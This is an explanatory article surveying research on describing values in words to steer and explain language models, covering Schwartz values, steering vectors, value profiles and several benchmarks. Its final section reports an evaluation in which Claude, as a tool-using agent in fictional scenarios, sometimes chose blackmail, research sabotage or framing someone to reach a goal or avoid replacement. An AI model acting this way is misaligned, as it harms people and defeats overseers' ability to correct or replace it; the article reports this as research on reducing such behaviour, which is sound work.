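# Describing Values in Words to Steer and Explain Language Models

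## What a value description is and how its claims are tested

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People who build on these models often describe in ordinary language what the model should care about, then either put that text before the user's question or train the model on it. Such a text is a value description, whether it is one word or a hundred pages long. People also use value descriptions to explain what a model has already written, for example by saying that a chatbot recommended the mountain route because it "values adventure".

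Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, used a very plain value description. Their system prompt (the text a developer places before the user's first message) contained the words "You value Stimulation" and a one-sentence definition of Stimulation as valuing "excitement, novelty, and challenge in life". Suppose a user asks this model whether to keep a steady job or join a start-up. The prompt may tilt the answer towards the start-up. It is a separate question whether "this model values Stimulation" helps anyone predict the answer when the next user asks about a mortgage, and another whether anything inside the model corresponds to the word. Each of these three claims needs different evidence, though it is easy to assume that if one is true, the others are too.

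### From one word to a developer's document

The shortest value description is a single word, such as "Stimulation", and its effect depends on what the model learned about that word in training. Adding a definition narrows the meaning. To vary the wording, Han and colleagues took five prompt templates from earlier studies and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 100 variants of the definition for each, which gave them 500 prompts to draw from. One template sets up a role-play about a person who rates the value 6 out of 6. Another is a survey question about the value with "Strongly agree" already filled in.

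A value profile describes one person or group in a short text. For Stimulation, it might read, "She has changed careers twice, gets restless in a routine, and would rather try a bad new restaurant than go back to a good one." A principle is a written rule for preferring one response to another ("choose the response that suggests something the user has not tried"). A constitution is a set of principles used to train a model or to explain a set of choices. The longest value descriptions are model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

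The longer a value description is, the harder it is to tell which part of it changed a model's answers. If adding one word changes them, that word is almost certainly the cause. But a single paragraph may be responsible for the whole effect of a forty-page document, and researchers can identify it only by removing or swapping paragraphs and testing again.

### Three claims and the test each one needs

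A value description steers a model if it changes the model's outputs in the direction described. Testing this requires a baseline in which the same model answers the same questions without the description. A second baseline, a prompt of the same length that names a different value, is also useful because almost any instruction changes a model's style a little. Answers that only grow longer or repeat a word such as "exciting" don't count as evidence of steering. A null result can also mislead. Han and colleagues suspected that values on which a model already scores high, such as Benevolence, leave little room for the score to rise.

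If a value description explains a model's choices, it should predict choices that nobody used to write it, because anyone who reads fifty answers can write a sentence that fits all fifty. To test the description, researchers hold back another fifty answers, give the description to a person or program that has not seen them, and count the correct predictions. The count means little without a comparison. If a model picks the cautious option nine times in ten, "it values Security" will predict 90% of its choices, but "it usually picks the cautious option" will predict just as many.

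Research on neurons, the single units inside a network, has long had the same problem. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful to what the model computes. It describes an early and widely copied test by Bills and colleagues, in which a second model is given only a neuron's description and predicts how strongly that neuron responds to each token of a text. Of 307,200 neurons, about 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect. Even a high score is ambiguous, because the second model may guess well for reasons unrelated to the description.

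The claim that a value description corresponds to something inside the model has two parts. An experimenter must be able to read from some part of the model's internal state whether a response expresses a value such as Stimulation, and changing that part must change the model's behaviour. Reading the value is weak evidence for the claim on its own, because a network carries a great deal of information that it never uses.

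A value description can steer a model's choices in one area without explaining its choices in others. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions about holidays. It picks the adventurous option 30 times with no system prompt and 80 times with "You value Stimulation", so the words steer its holiday advice. An analyst then describes the prompted model as valuing Stimulation and predicts that it will also favour the riskier job and the unfamiliar city. On 100 questions of that sort, it does so 32 times with the prompt and 30 times without it. The description is nearly worthless as an explanation of those choices, though the holiday result is still valid. Conversely, if a model favoured novelty whatever the prompt contained, the word "Stimulation" would predict its choices well, but adding it to the prompt would change them little.

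### The Schwartz circle

The word "Stimulation" comes from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) treats values as mental representations of goals that people need to cope with the demands of the body, of coordination with others and of the group's survival. Some of these goals are easy to pursue in a single action, while others conflict. He therefore places the values on a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones far apart.

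| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-Direction | Independent thought and action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change, bordering on self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards of competence |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
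| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conservation | Conformity | Holding back from what would upset others or break norms |
| Conservation | Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance, and protection for all people and for nature |

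Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) gives the conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism as examples that are found nearly everywhere. The borders between neighbouring values are drawn for convenience. A later version of the theory has 19 values, and some work on language models uses 20. Schwartz (2012), in *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values*, cites findings from 82 countries to support the theory across cultures.

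The circle is useful in experiments on models because it predicts changes in values the prompt never mentions. If the prompt "You value Stimulation" affects a model the way holding that value affects people, scores for Self-Direction and Hedonism should rise along with Stimulation, and scores for Security, Conformity and Tradition should fall. In people, the pattern is usually gradual. Religiosity, for example, is most closely associated with Tradition and least with Hedonism, and the association weakens step by step in both directions around the circle. A prompt that raised all ten scores would have changed something else, perhaps how readily the model agrees with questionnaire items.

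Finding the circle in a model does not prove that the model has values. Human writing mentions tradition and security in the same sentences often enough that a model could reproduce the arrangement from word use alone.

### A questionnaire made for people

Schwartz's usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short portraits, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for Hedonism, and mark how much each person resembles them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Han and colleagues gave models the 40-item and 57-item versions on a six-point scale. The questionnaire is short and available in dozens of languages. Because it covers all ten values, one run measures the target value along with its neighbours and opposites.

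Scores need to be corrected before they are compared, because some people give high answers to every item. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents the 21-item version, recommends subtracting each respondent's average across all items. If a model scores 4 on every item, and then 5 on every item under the Stimulation prompt, its raw Stimulation score rises by a point but its corrected score stays at zero. The corrected score is right, because Stimulation has not risen relative to the other values.

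A deeper doubt is that a model's answers may not mean what a person's would. Schwartz chose portraits on the assumption that people can recognise their own values by comparing themselves with others, even if they have never put those values into words. A model may have no values to recognise in this way. Hedonism is defined as pleasure for oneself, and the test item is about having a good time, so a model with the definition in its prompt can get the item "right" by matching one paraphrase to another. This would tell us little about the advice it gives on, for example, a mortgage. Schwartz also left context out of the items on purpose, because he wanted priorities that hold across situations, whereas a model's outputs can vary a good deal with context. Han and colleagues acknowledged that fixed answer formats have limits. They averaged over three phrasings of the instructions, and in a separate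 run let the models answer freely and had GPT-4o score the text from 0 to 10.

### Activations, probes and value vectors

To test the internal claim, researchers examine the numbers a model computes while producing its output. Current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, this list has 3,584 entries. Each layer reads a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed proportion in which the entries change together.

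One way to look for such a direction is a probe, a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read a property from activations. Another is the difference in means. Han and colleagues collected 26,334 real user queries that bear on Schwartz's values, had the model answer them, and sorted the answers for each value into those that express it and those that do not. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, and then over each set of answers. The value vector is the first average minus the second:

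*v* = mean(expressed) − mean(unexpressed)

Shrink the 3,584 entries to two. Say that two answers expressing Stimulation have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two others have (0, 0) and (2, 2). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so *v* = (3, 1). To steer, the experimenter adds a multiple of *v* to the activation *a* while the model is writing:

*a*\* = *a* + α*v*

With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3.5, 2.5). A larger α moves the activation further toward the value, and a negative α moves it away.

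A probe fitted to the same four points can use the direction (1, −1), because the first entry minus the second is 2 for both Stimulation answers and 0 for both others. This direction identifies the value without error, but it is a worse direction to push in. A step of (1, −1) from the average non-Stimulation answer, (1, 1), leads to (2, 0). The probe gives that point a score of 2, the same as real Stimulation answers, but those answers average (4, 2), so the step moves the second entry the wrong way.

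A direction that detects a value accurately is not necessarily the best one for steering a model toward it. Han and colleagues trained probes that reached an F1 score of about 0.95 (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are true, and 1 is perfect). They then steered with the probes' directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, with vectors from answers written under a value prompt, the probe directions raised the target value's score on the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) by 1.87 points, while the difference in means raised it by 2.84.

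Stronger steering also hurts the model's performance. Han and colleagues picked the largest α that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by less than five points, which was 4 for Qwen2.5-7B. They chose α and the layer using the PVQ itself, so their PVQ gains are probably somewhat inflated. The answer format matters at least as much. In English, the same kind of vector added 2.44 points on the six-point questionnaire, about half the scale's range, but only 1.12 points out of 10 when the model answered in its own words.

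Successful steering does not show that a vector carries the meaning of its value word. A vector can push a model towards Stimulation-like answers while having hardly any of the relations to other values that "Stimulation" has in Schwartz's theory. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that average activations with methods that search directly for a vector that produces the desired output, and found that the two steered about equally well. It also tested whether vectors for neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle were more alike than vectors for opposed ones. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation with the circle was between 0.27 and 0.51 for the averaging methods, but only between 0.03 and 0.12 for the searching methods.

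("Value" in reinforcement learning means expected success, and the vector that Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, computed by a difference in means concerns that different subject.)

### Language models as judges

When there are tens of thousands of answers, another language model, called an LLM judge, usually decides whether each one expresses a value such as Stimulation. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for two tasks. To sort answers for the value vectors, they gave it the value's definition, the question and the answer, and it returned one of five labels from "Strongly Opposes" to "Strongly Aligns". To measure steering, they gave it a steered and an unsteered answer to the same dilemma, and it returned the one that expressed the value more, or a tie. Both prompts instruct the model to judge by intent and behaviour rather than by phrases such as "I value".

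Three people checked 300 of the judge model's verdicts and agreed with 91.5% of them. Agreement was lowest for Self-Direction (85%) and highest for Universalism (98%), with Stimulation at 88%. Judge models agreed less with each other. When other models repeated the comparison of steered and unsteered answers, Fleiss' kappa was about 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), although the overall trends held.

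The evaluation is circular, even if the judge agrees with humans, because GPT-4o-mini both sorted the answers used to build the value vector and judged whether the vector worked. If GPT-4o-mini tends to count exclamation marks as excitement, for example, the vector will pick up that quirk and GPT-4o-mini will score it favorably as a judge. Han and colleagues repeated the evaluation with other judges, which is the right remedy as long as those judges don't share the quirk. The order of the answers also matters. The published template puts the unsteered answer first, so a judge that favors the second answer would inflate the apparent effect unless the experimenters also ran the comparison in reverse order.

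## Value profiles and value strengths written into the prompt

"You value Stimulation" describes millions of people equally well, so a model needs a longer value description to answer as one particular person would. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write this description. The model reads some of a person's existing ratings, for example which chatbot conversations she found toxic, and lists the values that might lie behind them. A second model then uses the list to predict her remaining ratings.

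The study used tasks on which reasonable people disagree, such as judging hate speech or the morality of an action. It aimed to predict each person's own answer, including the answers of people who rarely agree with the majority, whereas developers usually treat such disagreement as noise around one correct label.

### From ratings to a profile and back

A model called the encoder writes the profile. It is prompted to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the rater may hold, general enough to apply to other situations. Sorensen and colleagues tried three encoders from Google: two small Gemma 2 models and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The decoder, a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters, receives a question and a profile and outputs a probability for each possible answer.

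They trained the decoder and left the encoder unchanged. If they had trained both, the words in the profile could have lost their ordinary meanings, so that "dislikes profanity" came to mean "usually picks the second option" to the two models.

The encoder reads one part of each person's ratings, and the decoder predicts the rest. Half of the people supply the decoder's training data, and the other half appear only in the test. For comparison, Sorensen and colleagues also trained decoders that received the person's demographics, the person's raw ratings, or nothing instead of the profile.

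Accuracy is a blunt measure for this, because a profile can make the decoder surer of the right answer without changing its first choice. They measured usable information instead:

usable information = loss without the profile − loss with the profile

The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the decoder gave to the answer the person chose. If the profile raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, and the profile has contributed 0.18 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). This contribution depends on both the profile and the decoder. A profile scores zero if the decoder can't use it, even if every statement in it is true, and below zero if it makes the decoder's predictions worse.

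### What a profile is worth

Four of the six datasets were large enough for firm comparisons. OpinionQA contains answers to a US opinion survey, another dataset contains judgements of hate speech, and DICES contains judgements of toxic chatbot conversations. The fourth, ValuePrism, is unusual because it treats each value, right or duty as one rater of moral questions.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, Gemini profile | Nats from raw ratings | Nats from profile | Nats from demographics | Share of raw ratings kept |
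|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 52.0% | 60.3% | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.128 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 74.8% | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 76% |
| DICES | 71.8% | 75.7% | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.002 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 59.2% | 77.3% | 0.305 | 0.286 | none available | 94% |

Sorensen and colleagues conclude that profiles keep more than 70% of the usable information in the raw ratings, which is right for Gemini's profiles. But the ratings contain little usable information. On the three datasets with human raters, the profile removes only 10 to 12% of the loss that the decoder has when it knows nothing about the person, and the raw ratings don't remove much more. Most of what makes one person's answers differ from another's, or from her own on a different day, is in neither the profile nor the ratings.

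A value profile is as useful to the decoder as eight of a person's raw answers on OpinionQA, and as useful as four to eight ratings on the hate speech and DICES data. When sixteen or more ratings from a person are available, putting them in the prompt gives better predictions than using the profile, but the profile has the advantage that people can read it.

The quality of the encoder matters a good deal. On DICES, profiles written by the two Gemma encoders scored −0.015 and −0.038 nats, meaning the decoder did better with no profile than with theirs. This may be partly because DICES has only 160 raters, which left 80 for training.

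Demographics were nearly useless except on OpinionQA, where they slightly beat the profile. But the demographics there include political ideology, which is already close to a value description and gives 0.091 nats by itself, while race gives 0.004 and sex 0.002. The profile and demographics together reached 0.158 nats, as much as the raw answers.

The percentages mean little on the two small datasets. In one of them, the calculated share of information that the profile keeps is 220%, because the raw ratings supplied only 0.009 nats.

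### Changing a profile and sharing one

An advantage of a profile over a row of ratings is that a person could correct it. They might delete "high tolerance for offensive language", and the predictions should then change as someone reading the profile would expect. Sorensen and colleagues tested something close to this by swapping whole profiles. For each question, they ran the decoder with 100 profiles and kept the two whose predictions differed most. They then showed a Gemini model both profiles and both sets of predicted probabilities, and asked it to match each profile to its predictions.

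One question was whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. The decoder gave "immoral" a 94% probability when the profile put the collective good first, and "moral" a 92% probability when the profile stressed individual liberty. Gemini matched profiles to predictions correctly in 80 to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

So the decoder responds to the ordinary meaning of the words. But the test is easy, because it uses the most divergent pair out of 100 and a judge from the same model family as the encoder. No rater edited their own profile. Future work listed in the paper includes studying how a decoder handles a profile with conflicting values.

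Profiles can also sort people into groups. The method samples 100 profiles at random and searches for the two, four or eight that give the lowest total loss when each rater is assigned the one that best fits her known ratings. Unlike most clustering methods, it does not require the people in a group to have rated any of the same items. On DICES, two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information. One describes high tolerance for offensive language, and the other a strong reaction to overt negativity. On OpinionQA, two profiles split the raters largely into liberals and conservatives, although the encoder was not given their politics. On Hate speech and ValuePrism, two profiles kept none of the usable information, and eight kept 46% and 23%, respectively.

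Groups formed this way predicted ratings better than the best single demographic question. On DICES, for example, two shared profiles gave 0.064 nats, compared with 0.002 for the rater's country. The comparison somewhat favours the profiles, because assigning a new rater to a group requires some of her ratings, while she can state her country immediately.

### Whether the profile states the person's reasons

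A value profile can predict a person's ratings without correctly explaining them. Suppose a rater marks a string of crude jokes as harmless, and the encoder writes "values free expression". That may be her reason, but she may instead have heard so many such jokes at work that she no longer notices them, or think that a remark is toxic only if it has a victim, or have been clicking through quickly to finish. Under each of these explanations, we would expect her to rate the next crude joke as harmless too, so we can't use that rating to determine which is correct.

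The encoder has no special way of knowing which values lie behind a set of ratings. Its prompt includes the line "it is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive", and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could fit the same ratings and that the encoder may choose among them arbitrarily.

The grouping experiment makes the problem worse. On DICES, a profile written about the rater herself kept 71% of the usable information, while the best-fitting of eight shared profiles kept 93%, even though the encoder had nearly always written that profile about somebody else. On OpinionQA the shared profiles also did slightly better, at 77% against 74%. Some of this advantage probably arises because each of the eight profiles appears many times in the decoder's training. But if a description of a stranger predicts a person's ratings better than a description of her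 does, predictive success is poor evidence that a description captures her reasons.

One part of a profile can succeed while another fails. The two shared profiles for DICES describe opposite attitudes to offensive language, but both also list a preference for judging intention over impact, so that preference can't be what separates the groups.

One dataset, a set of British opinion ratings, allowed a more direct test because people had also written a few sentences to justify each answer. Sorensen and colleagues trained a decoder to predict those justifications. Examples of a person's earlier justifications improved its predictions, but profiles did not help significantly. The researchers note that a justification reflects a person's writing style as well as their values, and that this was their smallest dataset. Either could plausibly explain the result, but no other dataset included people's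 reasons in their own words.

ValuePrism is useful here because each "rater" is a value, so the right answer is known. A decoder given the value's name gets 0.358 nats, compared with 0.286 when given the profile that Gemini inferred. The inferred profile therefore recovers about 80% of the name's predictive power, but comparing predictions can't show whether the profile identifies the right value.

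The results support a more modest claim: a profile is a readable hypothesis about a person that predicts their ratings on new questions better than no information does, and the decoder interprets it according to its ordinary meaning. To show that a profile captures the person's reasons, an experimenter would have to write rival profiles that fit the old ratings equally well, find questions for which they lead to different predictions, and test which predictions are right. Asking the raters would also help, but the paper leaves for later work any study of how well people feel their profile represents them.

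### Judges that follow style before values

A developer may not need to know why users have their preferences if a model can follow a written description of them. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could do this when choosing between two responses. Two were reward models, which developers train to score a chatbot's responses so that the scores can guide its further training. The other four were general language models acting as LLM judges.

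The values came from the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire. Ten of its items place a respondent on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and one from survival (economic and physical security first) to self-expression. Ghate and colleagues identified 18 combinations of positions, such as religious and materialist, and chose one real respondent for each. They turned each respondent's answers into about 200 plain statements, like "I believe most people can be trusted". They also added four style preferences, each with two settings: long or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. Combining the 18 respondents with the 16 possible sets of style preferences gave 288 user profiles.

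The responses are artificial too. GPT-4o answered 24 real user questions twice each, once from each side of a survey item, and rewrote the answers in the different styles. In each test, a judge sees one profile and two responses and must pick the response that the user in the profile would prefer.

With no profile, the best model was right 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With the complete profile, it was right about 75% of the time. When a judge received only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy was above 99%, partly because Ghate and colleagues had discarded every conversation on which GPT-4.1 failed under exactly those conditions. This still shows that the responses contain the information a judge needs. The drop of about 25 points with the complete profile must come from the irrelevant statements, since the profile has only one relevant statement among some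 200 on subjects such as neighbours, bribery and the World Trade Organization.

Some of the difficulty may come from the choice of respondents. Ghate and colleagues picked the respondent with the most varied answers from each of the 18 types. The sample profile they print belongs to someone who would not like homosexuals as neighbours but agrees that homosexual couples are as good parents as others. If a user with that profile asks about gay rights, it isn't obvious which of these answers should guide the judge. The benchmark counts one as relevant and treats the other as a distraction. No respondent saw the two responses, so the "correct" choice is the one the designers think the profile implies. EVALUESTEER measures whether a judge follows a value description, but can't show whether the description predicts which response the person would choose.

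When the profile contained values, some judge models did better if asked to reason step by step before choosing. GPT-4.1-Mini gained five to six points and Qwen-2.5-7B gained two to four, while Gemini-2.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B did not improve. In one case, GPT-4.1-Mini without this reasoning chose a response that affirmed religious faith, although the user was secular. When it reasoned first, it picked out the profile's statement that God was unimportant in the user's life and changed its choice.

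The models failed most clearly when value and style conflicted. One response matched the user's values but was in a style she disliked, and the other was in her preferred style but matched her values less well. When the prompt did not specify which mattered more, all six models favoured style by an average margin of about 33 percentage points, which means they chose the style she preferred roughly two times in three. For one of the trained reward models, the margin was 46.6 points.

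Style still had more influence than values when Ghate and colleagues repeated the test with four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value statement. This suggests that the earlier result wasn't only due to four clear statements about style standing out more than 200 about values.

Judges may rank style above values, or they may be responding to whichever difference is larger. The style differences are obvious, with long responses averaging 218 words and concise ones 49. The value differences are often mild, since the response that counts as misaligned may only be more neutral than the other, as on abortion. Both explanations have the same effect on a user whose length preference outweighs her views in the judgment, but they call for different remedies. An explicit instruction to put values first did raise accuracy.

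Even with no profile in the prompt, the models tended to choose secular responses over religious ones, and most chose long, formal text. A description of a traditional user who likes short, warm answers has to counteract all of these defaults.

### Asking for a value at a chosen strength

The profiles so far state what someone values but seldom how much. A user who mildly prefers novelty and a user who has quit three jobs out of boredom might both be described by the word "Stimulation". In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked models to express a value at four strengths, from −2 ("strongly rejects") through −1 and +1 to +2 ("strongly values"). They tested ten models on 32 values. Twelve of the values come from a later version of Schwartz's theory, and the rest come from lists of moral foundations, duties and human rights.

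Checking whether a model complied required scoring the strength of values in its text, but the usual scoring method was unreliable. When several models rated the same text for the same value from −10 to 10, their scores spanned 7.1 points on average. For 48% of the texts, some models scored the text as supporting the value and others as opposing it.

Kim and colleagues therefore had models compare texts, on the idea that it is easier to say which of two texts supports Benevolence more than to put a number on either. For each value they collected 10,000 texts and many pairwise verdicts, and fitted a hidden strength θ to every text so that

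P(text *i* beats text *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

When two texts have equal strength (θ), each wins half of the comparisons between them, and a text whose θ is 1 higher than the other's wins 73%. The strengths are rescaled to run from −10 to 10, so the texts can serve as reference points on a scale for each value. On the Benevolence scale, a text about rescuing people from concentration camps scores 8.5, and one about failing to help an old lady up scores −7.5.

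To score a new response, the judge, Gemma-3-27B, ranks it together with five texts of known strength. It does this three times, with different texts each time. A response that always ranks just above a text at 4 and just below one at 8 gets a score between 4 and 8. This method cut the spread between models from 7.1 points to 2.8, and the share of texts that judges placed on opposite sides of zero from 48% to 29%, which is still high. Each value has its own scale, so a 6 for Power can't be compared with a 6 for Benevolence.

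### Which requests get through

Outputs generally moved in the direction requested, and moved further when the request was stronger. Requests to value something worked much better than requests to reject it, and the models differed widely. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4 shifted furthest in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude-4-Sonnet shifted least, and stayed near their usual level when prompted to reject prosocial values such as Benevolence. Gemma-3's place in the first group is somewhat less certain because it was also the judge.

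A refusal can look like a weak response to steering. One prompt described a person who "strongly rejects" the well-being of those close to them, and asked whether this person would give money to charity or keep it for a luxury. Gemini chose the luxury and was rude about charity. Claude refused to play the part on the grounds that it could normalise harmful attitudes toward loved ones. A judge that ranks texts by their support for Benevolence would presumably rank this refusal fairly high.

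Kim and colleagues also replaced the instruction with three short texts that the user had supposedly written or agreed with, so the model had to infer the user's values. The models ranked in roughly the same order, but the largest shifts shrank.

Prompts also shifted some values more easily than others. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights rose when the prompt asked for more of them but were hard to lower. Security mostly moved down, since the models' ordinary answers already scored high on it. Han and colleagues had suspected the same ceiling for Benevolence.

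Some of this resistance depends on how the request describes the value. Kim and colleagues compared asking for a value directly with asking for two narrower or related values that make it up. These are the average scores of the responses, on the scale from −10 to 10:

| Value (and the two components) | Reject, asked directly | Reject, through components | Value, asked directly | Value, through components |
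|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring, dependability) | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity (following rules, not upsetting others) | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Face, or public image (power, security) | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility (conformity, benevolence) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

When told to reject Conformity, the models still wrote answers that supported it (a score of 4.7), but when told to reject its two components instead, they wrote answers that opposed it (−1.7). A developer who tried only the direct request would have concluded that the models' support for Conformity could not be changed. Splitting a value into parts does not always help, since it made the rejection of Humility weaker.

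When a prompt asks for two compatible values, the effects roughly add up, and asking for twice as much of one value as of the other tilts the answer toward the first. When the values are opposed, the models tend to follow one request at the expense of the other. For example, requests to reject both Conformity and Hedonism often lowered one score sharply and left the other almost unchanged or slightly higher.

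When a prompt set five values at once, at strengths 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2, the outcome depended mostly on which value got the 2. The values that the prompt asked models to reject usually weakened without turning negative. Asking for strong Universalism pulled Benevolence up towards neutral even when the prompt asked models to strongly reject Benevolence, and it could pull Conformity down even when the prompt asked for more Conformity. The Schwartz circle would predict the effect on Benevolence, because Universalism and Benevolence are neighbours. The printed example prompts also limit answers to 100 words, which seems too short to express five values at four strengths.

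Profiles with many strengths can still help somewhat. Kim and colleagues built them for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the OpinionQA data, put them in the prompt, and had three models predict each group's most common answer. Compared with a prompt that only named the group, the profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. The effect varied widely by type of group. Phi-4 gained 13 points on religious groups but lost three on regional ones.

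## Teaching a value by examples and by explanation

A prompt that names a value moves most models towards it. Often, though, a model gets examples instead. A shopping assistant has only a record of what its owner bought, and a model in training gets thousands of approved answers. Such examples are usually consistent with several values, and also with mere habit.

### A patient and her family doctors

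*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) describes a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even when she has to wait longer. All of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. If an AI healthcare assistant infers that she values autonomy (having a say in her own treatment), it will recommend any doctor who explains things well, including a cardiologist. If it infers only that she prefers family doctors, it will recommend them even when they don't explain her options.

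The benchmark uses choices between AI agents. In one case, a user looking for an assistant for legal work repeatedly picks one that avoids causing harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and sends few updates. After up to 40 such choices, the test question swaps the pairing, so that one assistant avoids causing harm but sends few updates, and the other corrects past errors and sends frequent updates. The model must predict which one the user will choose.

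The "deeper" values are five from Schwartz's list and six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and fidelity. The superficial preferences are 20 pairs like formal or informal address, which crowdworkers had rated as shallow. The measure is the Deep Value Generalization Rate:

rate = test questions on which the model picks the option with the user's value / all test questions

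A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the superficial preference scores 0, and guessing gives 0.5. Nine models answered about 105,000 questions and scored 0.30 on average, with all nine below chance. The table also shows two variations that Ashkinaze and colleagues tried on a smaller sample.

| Model | Usual prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow underlying values |
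|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Larger models did no better. In five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model scored higher three times, and the average gap was only 0.07. Unsurprisingly, more examples did not help either, since each one contains the same coincidence and so can't separate the value from the preference. Which value was tested mattered somewhat more. Models followed tradition about half the time, and fidelity and self-improvement least often.

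Explicitly instructing models to choose "based on the user's underlying values and not their shallow preferences" raised the average from 0.30 to 0.33. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the models' short rationales often mentioned the superficial features.

But the instruction doesn't say what the user's values are. In a separate check, Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which value a user preferred and asked which of two unlabelled options the user would choose. The models were right 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people, so they can recognise a named value in an option. This task was easier because the models saw no earlier choices that could mislead them into predicting from a superficial preference. A fairer comparison would give the model the value's name along with the misleading examples.

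It is also debatable whether a low score is a mistake. The patient may simply want a family doctor, and her choices don't rule this out. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one. Their studies with people check the materials but don't include the main test, so people might score below 0.5 too. In the legal example, avoiding errors and correcting errors sound similar, while frequent and rare updates are easy to tell apart. The judges in EVALUESTEER also favoured style when it conflicted with values. The nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the examples are equally ambiguous for any model.

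### Written principles as training material

Developers face the patient's problem on a larger scale, because a set of approved answers rarely shows why someone approved them. One remedy is to write the reasons down. Training on written principles goes back to Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) describes both this method and OpenAI's 2024 "deliberative alignment" as training models towards reasoning based on written principles.

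More recently, developers have also taught a model the principles before it learns to chat. They have a language model write articles, stories and other documents about an AI that follows the principles, then continue basic training on those documents. This is called synthetic document fine-tuning or alignment midtraining. The constitutions have also grown longer, and Anthropic's January 2026 version is 84 pages.

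### Good behaviour with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training data at Anthropic. The company tested its own models, using training data those models had written and evaluations it had chosen.

The main evaluation puts Claude in three fictional scenarios as an agent with a goal and access to tools such as email. In each one, it finds an unethical way to reach the goal or avoid being replaced: blackmail, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs on average. Kutasov and colleagues then trained it further on different datasets:

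| Training data | What the answers contain | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, about 30 million tokens | Claude does not take the unethical option | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, about 30 million tokens | Claude does not take it and discusses its ethics and values | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | As above | about 1% |
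| Requests for advice, 3 million tokens | Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

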